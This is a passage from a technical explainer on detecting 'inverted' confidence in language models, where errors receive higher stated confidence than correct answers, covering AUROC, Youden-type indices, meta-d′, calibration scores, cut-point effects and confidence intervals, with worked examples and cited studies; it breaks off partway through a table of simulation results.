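# When a language model is more confident in its errors than in its correct answers: measuring and diagnosing inverted confidence

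## What it means for confidence to point the wrong way

Confidence elicitation means asking a language model how sure it is of an answer. Developers use the reply to decide which answers to release and which a person should check. They assume that the model reports more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. In inversion, also known as inverted monitoring, the model's confidence is systematically higher on its errors than on its correct answers.

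Suppose a model wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, with a confidence of 95 out of 100, and correctly answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, with a confidence of 60. For these two questions, its confidence points the wrong way because it is higher for the error than for the correct answer.

Confidence is inverted when errors get higher confidence than correct answers in most pairs of one error and one correct answer, over enough answers that luck is a poor explanation. A single pair, such as an error at 95% confidence and a correct answer at 60%, is not evidence of inversion. A model with perfectly accurate confidence would still get one in twenty of its 95% answers wrong and six in ten of its 60% answers right, so it would regularly produce such pairs. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports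 that for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random error with probability 0.778. The model's confidence was therefore fairly useful, yet the error ranked higher in about 22 of every 100 pairs, counting ties as half.

The direction of confidence depends on how wrong answers compare with correct ones, so a large number of confident errors is not enough to show inversion either. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs stated a confidence of 80 or more on 120 of 167 wrong answers. Those errors would mislead anyone who trusts an 80, but if the same models had stated 80 or more on nearly all of their correct answers, their confidence would still point the right way, though only weakly.

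### How evaluators obtain a confidence

A probe is a question or forced choice that makes a model express confidence. The most common probe asks for a number, and the model's reply is called its verbalized confidence.

Another approach is to have the model act on its answer. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) used questions such as which of 0.000999 and 0.00100 is larger. The model then made two choices about each answer: keep it or withdraw it, and bet on being right or decline the bet. The design adapts a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith, in which people answered questions and then decided which answers to volunteer. The two choices can contradict each other. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, found that Google's small model Gemma 3 1B both withdrew and bet on 17% of its correct answers.

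Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the model doesn't have to state how confident it is. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator uses the probability of the letter the model chose. On an open question, the model first writes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of "true" and "false".

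These methods measure different things. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares them by AUROC, the standard name for the pairwise probability that was 0.778 for GPT-3.5. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate correct answers from errors, and anything lower means inversion. On two question sets, AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and from 0.51 to 0.68 for stated numbers. A finding of inversion therefore applies to a model only under the method used to measure its confidence.

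### Monitoring and control

The word "monitoring" comes from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into an object-level, which does the work of learning or recalling, and a meta-level, which tracks how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow of instructions back down. A student is monitoring when she feels unsure of a date, and exercising control when she goes back to her notes. Her confidence in an answer she has already produced is retrospective monitoring.

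The distinction between monitoring and control matters when choosing a probe, because asking for a confidence score tests only monitoring, while asking the model to keep or withdraw its answer also tests control. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model may represent the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it. For example, a model could have good information about its errors and still keep every answer.

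Nelson and Narens wanted psychologists to treat introspective reports as data in need of explanation. They compared this to the way a specialist in optics studies a telescope, distortions included, whereas an early astronomer assumed that it gave a true picture of the sky. The advice suits language models at least as well. A stated confidence of "95" is more text from the same model that wrote the answer, and only measurement can show whether it carries any information about that answer.

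In April 2026, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the term "inverted monitoring" to language models that withdraw their correct answers more often than their incorrect ones. The idea came from clinical personality tests, which include scales to detect people who, for example, answer "true" to everything. Cacioli has since withdrawn the paper's main example, DeepSeek-R1, as a scoring artefact, but the definition remains in the November replacement.

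### Four patterns that look alike

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties of a confidence signal. Calibration is agreement between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, so about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from errors, whatever its absolute level. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of a respondent who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every error. This respondent discriminates perfectly but is massively overconfident.

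Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, and an overconfident model can still be less confident in its errors than in its correct answers. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the probabilities that Microsoft-Decision-1 gave its chosen answers on medical questions were off by 33 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. Yet the AUROC was 0.811, so the model did tend to give its errors lower probabilities.

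Confidence is uninformative when it varies from answer to answer in a way unrelated to correctness. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports roughly this for factual multiple-choice questions, where verbalized confidence was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy before any special training.

Blanket confidence hardly varies. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on images under 19 conditions, many of them degraded. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout, and was 0.87 in a low-light condition where only 22% of its answers were right. The opposite pattern is blanket withdrawal, in which a model retracts nearly all its answers, right or wrong. Whether a model looks blanket-confident can depend on the evaluator's threshold for low confidence. If the evaluator flags only scores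 below 50, a model that gives 92 to its errors and 97 to its correct answers looks blanket-confident, although it ranks every correct answer above every error.

Confidence is inverted only if it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, reported AUROC values between 0.28 and 0.36 for stated confidence in four families of open models, on questions that mixed ordinary facts with fabrications such as a syndrome with a made-up name. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a negative correlation between confidence and correctness for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. In the same study, DeepSeek V4 was almost uniformly confident, averaging 88 with very little spread.

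People confuse overconfidence with inversion more often than any other two of these patterns. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, stating 95% confidence on every correct answer and 85% on every error. Its average confidence is 91% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is grossly overconfident. But its confidence is not inverted, because it is higher on correct answers than on errors, and a user who accepted only the answers given at 95% would accept no errors.

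Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, stating 75% confidence in every correct answer and 100% in every error. Its average confidence is 80%, the same as its accuracy. Comparing only these averages would miss the problem, even though every answer given with 100% confidence is wrong. Checking calibration at each confidence level would reveal it. A model that is calibrated at every level cannot be inverted, because higher confidence must then mean a higher share of correct answers.

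### Why direction matters for human review

Many systems automatically withhold low-confidence answers or send them to another model or a person. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical example, in which a system signals uncertainty when evidence conflicts so that the case goes to a clinician. Handling low-confidence answers separately saves work only if errors are more common among them than among the rest.

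The invented figures below show what happens otherwise. Each row describes a model that gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. The system releases the answers the model keeps and sends the rest to a reviewer.

| Pattern | Correct answers released | Errors released | Errors sent to review | Share of released answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful confidence | 76 | 8 | 12 | 10% |
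| Uninformative confidence | 56 | 14 | 6 | 20% |
| Blanket confidence | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Blanket withdrawal | 4 | 1 | 19 | 20% |
| Inversion | 40 | 18 | 2 | 31% |

With uninformative or blanket confidence, the released answers are as reliable as they would be with no filter, and with inverted confidence they are less reliable. The reviewer in the last row reads 42 answers and finds 2 errors, while 42 answers picked at random would contain about 8. Overconfidence has no row because its effect depends on how the system uses the confidence scores. If the reviewer reads the lowest-scored answers first, overstating every score by 20 points doesn't change the order.

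### Four candidate explanations

When a model is more confident in its errors than in its correct answers, the cause may be the software, the method of eliciting confidence, the test items, the model's self-assessment, or some combination of these. The order in which an evaluator checks them matters, because a fault in an earlier one can look like a fault in any of the later ones.

The first thing to check is the evaluation software, which extracts an answer and a confidence from the model's text and then grades the answer. Each step can introduce a value that didn't come from the model. If the software records a refusal as a wrong answer with full confidence, it creates a confident error. It also creates one if it rejects a confident answer of "H₂O" because the answer key has "H2O". Cacioli found both faults in the data behind the April papers. If the evaluator has saved the raw outputs,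 this check needs no new runs of the model. Later tests are unreliable without it, because a reworded question that goes through the same faulty grader can produce the same false inversion.

The next possible cause is the method used to elicit confidence. A model may treat the option to withdraw an answer as a cue to be cautious, and retract answers it would have rated at 90. If the inversion disappears when the same model gives numerical confidence ratings for the same answers, the elicitation method is the more likely cause.

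The choice of test questions can also cause an inversion. Many people wrongly believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, and a model trained on human text may confidently give the same answer. A test full of such questions could invert the confidence of a model that is usually more confident when it is right. The mix of correct answers also matters. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) covers eight models that answered "yes" or "no" to questions about brain scans. On one collection of scans, the sign of the correlation between confidence and correctness reflected only which of the two words a model stated more confidently. On a second collection, the sign flipped for all eight models.

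The evaluator has good grounds to blame self-assessment only after ruling out these explanations. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, distinguishes two faults in self-assessment. A model may not register its error, or it may register doubt internally but not express it. Qwen2-VL-2B seems to have the second fault. Its stated confidence detected errors at or near chance in most conditions, while a confidence measure taken from inside the model detected errors in the same predictions with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.99.

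## Measuring the direction of confidence

The simplest confidence signal has two values. The evaluator probes the model by asking it to keep or withdraw each answer, and counts a kept answer as high confidence and a withdrawn one as low. The evaluator also grades the answers and sorts them into four cells by correctness and confidence. Suppose a model answers 500 questions, gets 400 right, and keeps 240 of its correct answers and 80 of its errors.

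| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (high confidence) | a = 240 | b = 80 | 320 |
| Withdrawn (low confidence) | c = 160 | d = 20 | 180 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The model answers 80% of all questions correctly, but only 75% of the answers it keeps are correct (240 of 320), compared with 89% of the answers it withdraws (160 of 180).

### Indices for a two-valued signal

The kept-error rate, L, is the share of errors that the model keeps: b/(b + d) = 80/100 = 0.80. The withdrawn-correct rate, Fp, is the share of correct answers that it withdraws: c/(a + c) = 160/400 = 0.40. The inversion index, RBS, is the withdrawal rate on correct answers minus the withdrawal rate on errors:

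RBS = Fp − (1 − L) = 0.40 − 0.20 = +0.20

RBS is above zero, so the signal is inverted. Cacioli took the three abbreviations from the MMPI-3, a clinical personality questionnaire, but RBS is Youden's J, a 1950 index for rating diagnostic tests, with the sign reversed. J is the share of correct answers kept minus the share of errors kept, here 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20.

To compute AUROC, the evaluator pairs every correct answer with every error, which makes 400 × 100 = 40,000 pairs. The model keeps the correct answer and withdraws the error in 240 × 20 = 4,800 pairs, and does the reverse in 160 × 80 = 12,800. The other 22,400 pairs are ties, because the model keeps both answers or withdraws both. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (4,800 + 11,200)/40,000 = 0.40.

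The same count gives a general rule. If H is the share of correct answers the model keeps, the correct answer ranks higher in a fraction H(1 − L) of the pairs and ties in a fraction HL + (1 − H)(1 − L). The first fraction plus half the second is (1 + H − L)/2. Since H = 1 − Fp, this equals (1 − RBS)/2.

Two more indices are common in the literature. The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Goodman–Kruskal gamma compares each correct answer's confidence with each error's, ignoring ties. It equals the number of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher minus the number in which the error ranks higher, divided by the sum of the two numbers.

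| Index | Formula | Value in the example | Inverted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBS | c/(a + c) − d/(b + d) | +0.20 | above 0 |
| Youden's J | a/(a + c) − b/(b + d) | −0.20 | below 0 |
| AUROC | (1 − RBS)/2 | 0.40 | below 0.5 |
| Phi | (ad − bc)/√[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | −0.17 | below 0 |
| Gamma | (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) | −0.45 | below 0 |

For a two-valued signal, these indices always agree on direction because the direction of each depends only on whether ad is larger than bc. Their agreement is therefore not extra evidence. If RBS is above zero and AUROC is above 0.5 on the same table, there is an arithmetic mistake. The first version of Cacioli's paper presented the screen as a predictor of how well a model's confidence could filter its answers, but it measured both on the same items and largely the same choices. The November version calls that comparison "close to circular" and keeps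 it only as description.

The indices differ in size. Gamma looks more than twice as strong as J in the example because it discards the 22,400 ties. Phi depends on how many answers are correct. If the model had answered 490 of the 500 questions correctly, with the same shares of correct answers and errors given high confidence, phi would shrink from −0.17 to −0.06, while AUROC would stay at 0.40. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses AUROC to avoid this dependence, since the models it covers declined to answer 6% to 83% of the time, depending on the condition.

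L and Fp are worth reporting even when another index has already established the direction. An RBS of +0.20 could come from a model that keeps all of its errors and 80% of its correct answers, or from one that keeps 25% of its errors and 5% of its correct answers. An evaluator would look for different causes because the first model keeps most of its answers and the second withdraws most of them.

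### Numerical confidence and ties

A numerical confidence needs no division into high and low. AUROC works on the raw values, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the standard formula:

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

Here C⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer and C⁻ is the confidence of a randomly chosen error. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve the evaluator draws by lowering a cutoff from the top of the confidence scale to the bottom. At each cutoff, the graph plots the share of correct answers with confidence at or above it against the share of errors with confidence at or above it. The area under the curve equals the pairwise probability. The curve follows the diagonal if the confidence signal is uninformative and runs mostly below it if the signal is inverted.

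The second term of the formula matters a great deal for verbalized confidence, because models repeat the same few numbers, so a large share of the pairs are ties. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions.

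Some published AUROC formulas give no credit for ties. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) counts only the pairs in which the correct answer has strictly higher confidence. This makes little difference for token probabilities, which rarely tie, but it can make a useful two-valued signal look severely inverted. Suppose the signal is whether a model keeps its answer, and it keeps 90% of its correct answers and 75% of its errors. The correct answer ranks strictly higher in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of pairs, so the strict formula gives 0.225. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.575. Evaluators who get a surprisingly low AUROC from their own code should first check how it handles ties.

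Gamma also has a problem with ties, because it discards them. In *New improved gamma*, Higham and Higham (2018) ran simulations with a known true gamma. In all but five simulations, an estimate from the ROC curve was closer to the true value than the traditional estimate was.

AUROC ranges from 0 to 1, and a perfectly inverted signal scores 0. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) correctly describes values below 0.5 as an "antipredictive (inverted) signal". However, Steyvers and colleagues give the range as 0.5 to 1, as does *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026). Readers who believe this narrower range may mistake an AUROC of 0.40 for a software fault or noise around chance.

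### How the cut point changes the verdict

L, Fp and RBS need a two-valued signal, so an evaluator who wants them for numerical confidence must choose a cut point. That choice can reverse the apparent direction. In this invented case, a model states only three values:

| Stated confidence | Share of correct answers | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 10% |
| 90 | 40% | 80% |
| 60 | 30% | 10% |

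With the cut at 100, the model has high confidence on 30% of its correct answers and 10% of its errors, so RBS is −0.20 and the signal looks useful. With the cut at 90, it has high confidence on 70% of its correct answers and 90% of its errors, so RBS is +0.20 and the signal looks inverted. AUROC on the raw values is exactly 0.50. If AUROC is below 0.5, RBS is above zero for at least one cut point, but the converse does not hold.

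In one data set from Cacioli's November reanalysis, 33 models each answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli's screen labels a signal Invalid if the model keeps at least 95% of its errors, withdraws at least half of its correct answers, or has an RBS above zero, in each case with a margin for chance. It labels a signal Valid only if the model is measurably more confident when it is right.

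With the cut point at 50, 24 of the 33 models were Invalid. The typical model had stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions, so almost every answer counted as high confidence whether or not it was right. The Invalid results therefore reflected high confidence in nearly all answers rather than greater confidence in the wrong ones. With the cut point between 90 and 95, where the models divide their answers, 28 or 29 of the 33 were Valid. At 100 the result reversed again, because most correct answers fell below the cut point and counted as withdrawn. The answers and stated confidence values were the same throughout. AUROC on the raw values, which doesn't depend on a cut point, ranged from 0.498 to 0.806 and averaged 0.697.

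The same swing appeared in another team's data. Cacioli reanalysed published answers from 11 models on 10 benchmarks. Of the 110 model-benchmark combinations, 94 were Invalid at a cut point of 50, but about half were Valid at cut points between 90 and 95.

Splitting each model's scores at their median gives a result that depends on the rule for ties, because so many scores equal the median. When Cacioli counted those scores as high, 31 of the 33 models were Valid, but when he counted them as low, 28 were Invalid.

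A signal can be rated Valid at a well-chosen cut point and still be nearly useless. Google's Gemma 3 12B was Valid at a cut point of 95, yet its AUROC on the raw values was 0.505, close to chance. Trying many cut points also makes an uninformative signal more likely to pass by luck. Cacioli recommends fixing one cut point in advance, ideally the threshold the deployed system will use, and reporting AUROC on the raw values separately. AUROC should carry more weight in judging direction because it uses all the scores. The verdict at the cut point indicates only what to expect from a system that releases answers at that threshold.

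### What a negative meta-d′ means

Psychologists often prefer another measure of discrimination, meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime"), because AUROC tends to rise when the task gets easier. It comes from signal detection theory, which treats a choice between two alternatives as a noisy reading on a scale. The distance between the average readings for the two alternatives, in units of the noise, is d′. For example, if the task is to say whether a sentence is positive or negative, then

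d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* recommends comparing meta-d′ with the model's measured d′, either by subtraction or as a ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information used to produce the answers.

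Servajean and Servajean found a case in which this correction reverses a ranking. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing. But DeepSeek's task was easier for it, and Mistral's confidence reflected a larger fraction of the information available. Meta-d′ is therefore helpful for comparing how well two models monitor themselves on tasks of different difficulty, but measuring the direction of confidence is simpler.

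Researchers interpret negative meta-d′ values in two ways. *Contested science*, a study of how people interpret evidence, treats them as performance below chance, meaning that confidence tends to be higher on errors. Moses‐Payne, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice*, argue that zero is the theoretical minimum, so a negative value reflects estimation error. They kept negative values in their analysis, reasoning that the same error affects every estimate but is only visible below zero.

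Sample size largely reconciles the two readings. Each child or adolescent in that study rated only 80 decisions, so a person whose confidence is barely informative could easily get a negative estimate by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a clearly negative value from thousands of a model's answers. Such a value suggests that the assumption of an ideal observer has failed, since an ideal observer would never be systematically more confident in its errors. The minus sign then means much the same as an AUROC below 0.5, but the size of the value has no natural interpretation. The ratio is even riskier to interpret because it also turns negative if d′ is negative, which happens when a model does worse than chance on the task itself.

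Estimates of meta-d′ become unreliable in several common situations, most seriously with open-ended questions, where the model doesn't choose between two alternatives and d′ has no clear meaning. Some evaluators substitute "correct" and "wrong" for the two alternatives. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio stays near 1 whatever the quality of the model's confidence. An earlier version of that paper made this mistake. The objection also seems to apply to the ratios Dai and Wang report, since they defined both quantities by correctness on four-option questions and free-form arithmetic.

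Low accuracy and small samples also make the ratio less reliable. According to the simulations in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, repeated measurements of the ratio correlate at only about 0.4 when people are right 60% of the time and complete 400 to 600 trials. At 80% accuracy the correlation is about 0.8. Very high accuracy requires large samples too, because errors become scarce. Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 sentences for each estimate on their easiest task and 10,000 on the others.

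Sparse data can also make a fitted measure depend on how the evaluator groups the scores. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) fitted a related sensitivity measure to answers from Mistral 7B. The estimates were mostly between 1.5 and 2, and switching from equal-width to equal-count groups changed them by 0.45 on average but hardly changed AUROC.

Every alternative has problems. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures and found that many depend strongly on task performance and most have poor test-retest reliability. AUROC is the better choice for measuring direction alone because it requires no fitted model and works with any question format.

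### Scores that miss direction

The most common calibration score in the literature cannot reveal an inversion. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |confidence − accuracy|

where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. The two invented models below each divide their answers into equal halves.

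| | Confidence and accuracy, first half | Confidence and accuracy, second half | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% stated, 85% correct | 75% stated, 65% correct | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 80% stated, 70% correct | 70% stated, 80% correct | 0.10 | 0.43 |

Both models are right 75% of the time, and both have a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy in each half. Model A is overconfident in both halves, but the answers it is surer of are more often correct. Model B is inverted, but its average confidence matches its accuracy, whereas Model A's is 10 points too high. A reader who looked only at averages and ECE would probably choose Model B.

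ECE can also rank an uninformative confidence signal above an informative one. Cacioli compares two models. The first is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence on every answer. The second is right 80% of the time and states 95% confidence on its correct answers and 60% on its errors. The first has an ECE of zero and the second has an ECE of 0.16, even though only the second model's confidence separates all its errors from its correct answers.

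The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an error as 0. Statisticians split it into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration gap, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far each confidence group's accuracy lies from overall accuracy. It squares those distances, so it is also unsigned. In Model B, the groups are right 70% and 80% of the time, each 5 points from the overall 75%, so resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025. If Model B swapped its labels, stating 80% for the more accurate half and 70% for the less accurate half, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its resolution would still be 0.0025. The full Brier score would improve from 0.195 to 0.185, but neither score alone shows the direction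 of confidence.

Information measures also don't show whether confidence is higher for correct answers or for errors. To avoid the problems with meta-d′, Cacioli uses the mutual information between correctness and confidence, divided by the total uncertainty about correctness. For the model that keeps 240 correct answers and 80 errors, this ratio is about 0.03, and it would be the same if every "kept" and "withdrawn" label were swapped. High resolution or high mutual information shows that confidence is related to correctness, but the evaluator needs a signed index to determine the direction.

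Even AUROC does not show direction if the evaluator reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* recommends this for gene activity, where low activity can be as useful as high activity for identifying a tumour type. Doing the same with a model's confidence would turn an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60 and conceal the inversion. Reversing the confidence signal in practice requires separate evidence that the reversal will hold on new questions.

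### Across answers and across models

Inversion is a pattern across the answers of a single model. Studies that compare several models can find a different but similar-sounding pattern, in which less accurate models are generally more confident. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025) tested 12 models on 655 medical licensing questions, each in its original wording and two paraphrases. Across models and medical specialties, the correlation between accuracy and average confidence on correct answers was −0.40. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 76%.

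This result matters to a hospital choosing between models, because the model that sounds surest may be among the worst. It has no bearing on whether any of the models is more confident in its errors than in its correct answers. The study's figures for each model answer that question:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence when correct | Average confidence when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
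| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74 | 70.5 | 67.4 | +3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 64.4 | 59.0 | +5.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72 | 68.9 | 67.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 66 | 84.5 | 83.3 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63 | 59.5 | 53.6 | +5.9 |
| Llama OpenBio | 59 | 77.7 | 78.1 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 59 | 87.2 | 85.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 58 | 58.6 | 56.5 | +2.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 51 | 85.5 | 83.0 | +2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49 | 81.6 | 82.9 | −1.2 |
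| Llama-3-8B | 48 | 79.7 | 80.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46 | 74.5 | 76.4 | −1.9 |

Eight of the 12 models were more confident when they were right. Four were more confident when they were wrong, but the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen2-7B. That difference was small, at 1.9 points. Given the reported spread, it would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.47 if Qwen2-7B's scores were roughly bell-shaped. The study's text gives 5.4 points as the largest difference, but its table has 5.9 for Llama-3-70B. With either figure, confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly in every model, which summarizes the study better than "inverted" does.

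Pooling the answers of several models can create an inversion that none of them has. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, with a stated confidence of 65% on its correct answers and 60% on its errors. Another answers 50 of 100 correctly, with 85% on its correct answers and 80% on its errors. Within each model, every correct answer has higher confidence than every error, so the AUROC is 1. But most of the errors come from the second model, whose confidence is higher than the first model's on every answer, so the AUROC for the pooled answers is 0.46. An evaluator should therefore compute AUROC separately for each model before averaging or comparing the results.

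Confidence can be informative within each model even if it is less informative in more accurate models. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli measured token-probability confidence in four small open models on trivia questions. The first two versions of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00. All four models had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86, so none was inverted. However, the grading software had marked many correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences, which affected the wordiest model most. After Cacioli corrected the grades, the correlation weakened to −0.80 on the trivia questions and was zero on a second question set.

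*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a more recent study, reports that a single model's confidence was about 5 points higher on correct answers than on errors, after adjusting for the strength and quality of the evidence in each case and the wording of the prompt. AUROC was 0.873, but it was calculated from few errors and a handful of distinct confidence values.

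## Telling a real inversion from chance, and how often one is found

A model that answers 98% of 1,000 questions correctly produces 980 correct answers and 20 errors. Every measure of whether confidence is inverted compares these two groups, so for an accurate model, its precision is limited far more by the number of errors than by the number of questions.

AUROC shows this most simply. Even if confidence has nothing to do with correctness, AUROC will miss 0.5 by some amount on any one test. Its standard error is then approximately

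SE = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12 × n₊ × n₋)]

where n₊ is the number of correct answers and n₋ is the number of errors. If correct answers greatly outnumber errors, this is close to 1/√(12n₋), which depends on the errors alone. With 100 errors, an uninformative signal will land within 0.06 of 0.5 on 95% of tests. With 10 errors, the margin is 0.18. An AUROC of 0.40 is therefore strong evidence of inversion with 100 errors and very weak evidence with 10. A model with no errors has no AUROC at all, which happened to GPT-5.5 on the 108 diagnostic choices in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*.

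### An interval for the inversion index

RBS is a difference between two proportions, the withdrawal rate on correct answers (p₁) and the withdrawal rate on errors (p₂). The statistician Robert Newcombe published a method for such differences in 1998 that works reasonably well in small samples. It starts with a Wilson interval for each proportion:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n)

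where n is the number of answers in the group and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the two intervals run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, the limits for RBS are

lower = RBS − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²]

upper = RBS + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²]

The model from the previous section made 100 errors in 500 answers and had an RBS of +0.20. The table compares it with a model that has the same rates but only 50 answers.

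| Step | 100 errors in 500 answers | 10 errors in 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal rate on correct answers | 160/400 = 0.40 | 16/40 = 0.40 |
| Wilson interval | 0.353 to 0.449 | 0.263 to 0.554 |
| Withdrawal rate on errors | 20/100 = 0.20 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Wilson interval | 0.133 to 0.289 | 0.057 to 0.510 |
| Lower limit of RBS | 0.20 − √(0.047² + 0.089²) = +0.10 | 0.20 − √(0.137² + 0.310²) = −0.14 |
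| Upper limit of RBS | 0.20 + √(0.049² + 0.067²) = +0.28 | 0.20 + √(0.154² + 0.143²) = +0.41 |

With 100 errors, the whole interval is above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 10 errors, the same RBS could also come from a mildly useful signal. Collecting more correct answers would hardly help, because 10 errors would leave an interval from −0.11 to +0.34 even if the evaluator knew the withdrawal rate on correct answers exactly. Excluding zero at these rates takes about 30 errors, which means 150 questions for a model that is right 80% of the time and 1,500 for one that is right 98% of the time.

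For numerical confidence, evaluators usually bootstrap an interval for AUROC. They randomly resample the model's answers with replacement, keeping the original sample size, and compute AUROC. They repeat this a thousand times or more and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. This interval can be badly misleading when the model made few errors.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a case where the bootstrap interval was probably too narrow. The atlas covers 33 models that answered MMLU questions, sorted into six subject groups. On natural science, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.485 with a bootstrap interval of 0.469 to 0.497. That looks like a small but significant inversion, but the model made only seven errors in 171 answers. The figures are what one would get if all seven errors had the same top confidence and five of the 164 correct answers had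 a lower one. Resampling cannot produce a low-confidence error when the data contain none, so the bootstrap treats the kept-error rate as exactly 100%. If only the top value counts as high confidence, RBS on those assumed counts is +0.03, and Newcombe's interval runs from −0.32 to +0.07, which includes zero. Cacioli describes the result as chance performance, which seems right.

### From intervals to verdicts

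Cacioli's screen uses intervals to separate an established fault from a suspected one.

| Index | Suspicious value | Invalid only if |
|---|---|---|
| Kept-error rate (L) | 0.95 or more | the Wilson interval's lower limit is above 0.90 |
| Withdrawn-correct rate (Fp) | 0.50 or more | the Wilson interval's lower limit is above 0.40 |
| RBS | above 0 | the whole Newcombe interval is above 0 |

A suspicious value that fails the stricter condition makes the signal Indeterminate. If no value is suspicious, the signal is Valid when the whole RBS interval is below zero, and otherwise Indeterminate. The screen doesn't compute an index from fewer than 10 relevant answers. Only the RBS row concerns inversion, so an Invalid verdict is evidence of inversion only when it comes from RBS.

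Cacioli tested the screen on simulated models whose behaviour was known in advance, running 2,000 tests on each policy. Each test had 500 answers, with either 40 or 150 errors. The last two columns give the percentages of Valid, Indeterminate and Invalid verdicts, in that order.

| Policy | Correct answers kept | Errors kept | With 40 errors | With 150 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly inverted | 20% | 80% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
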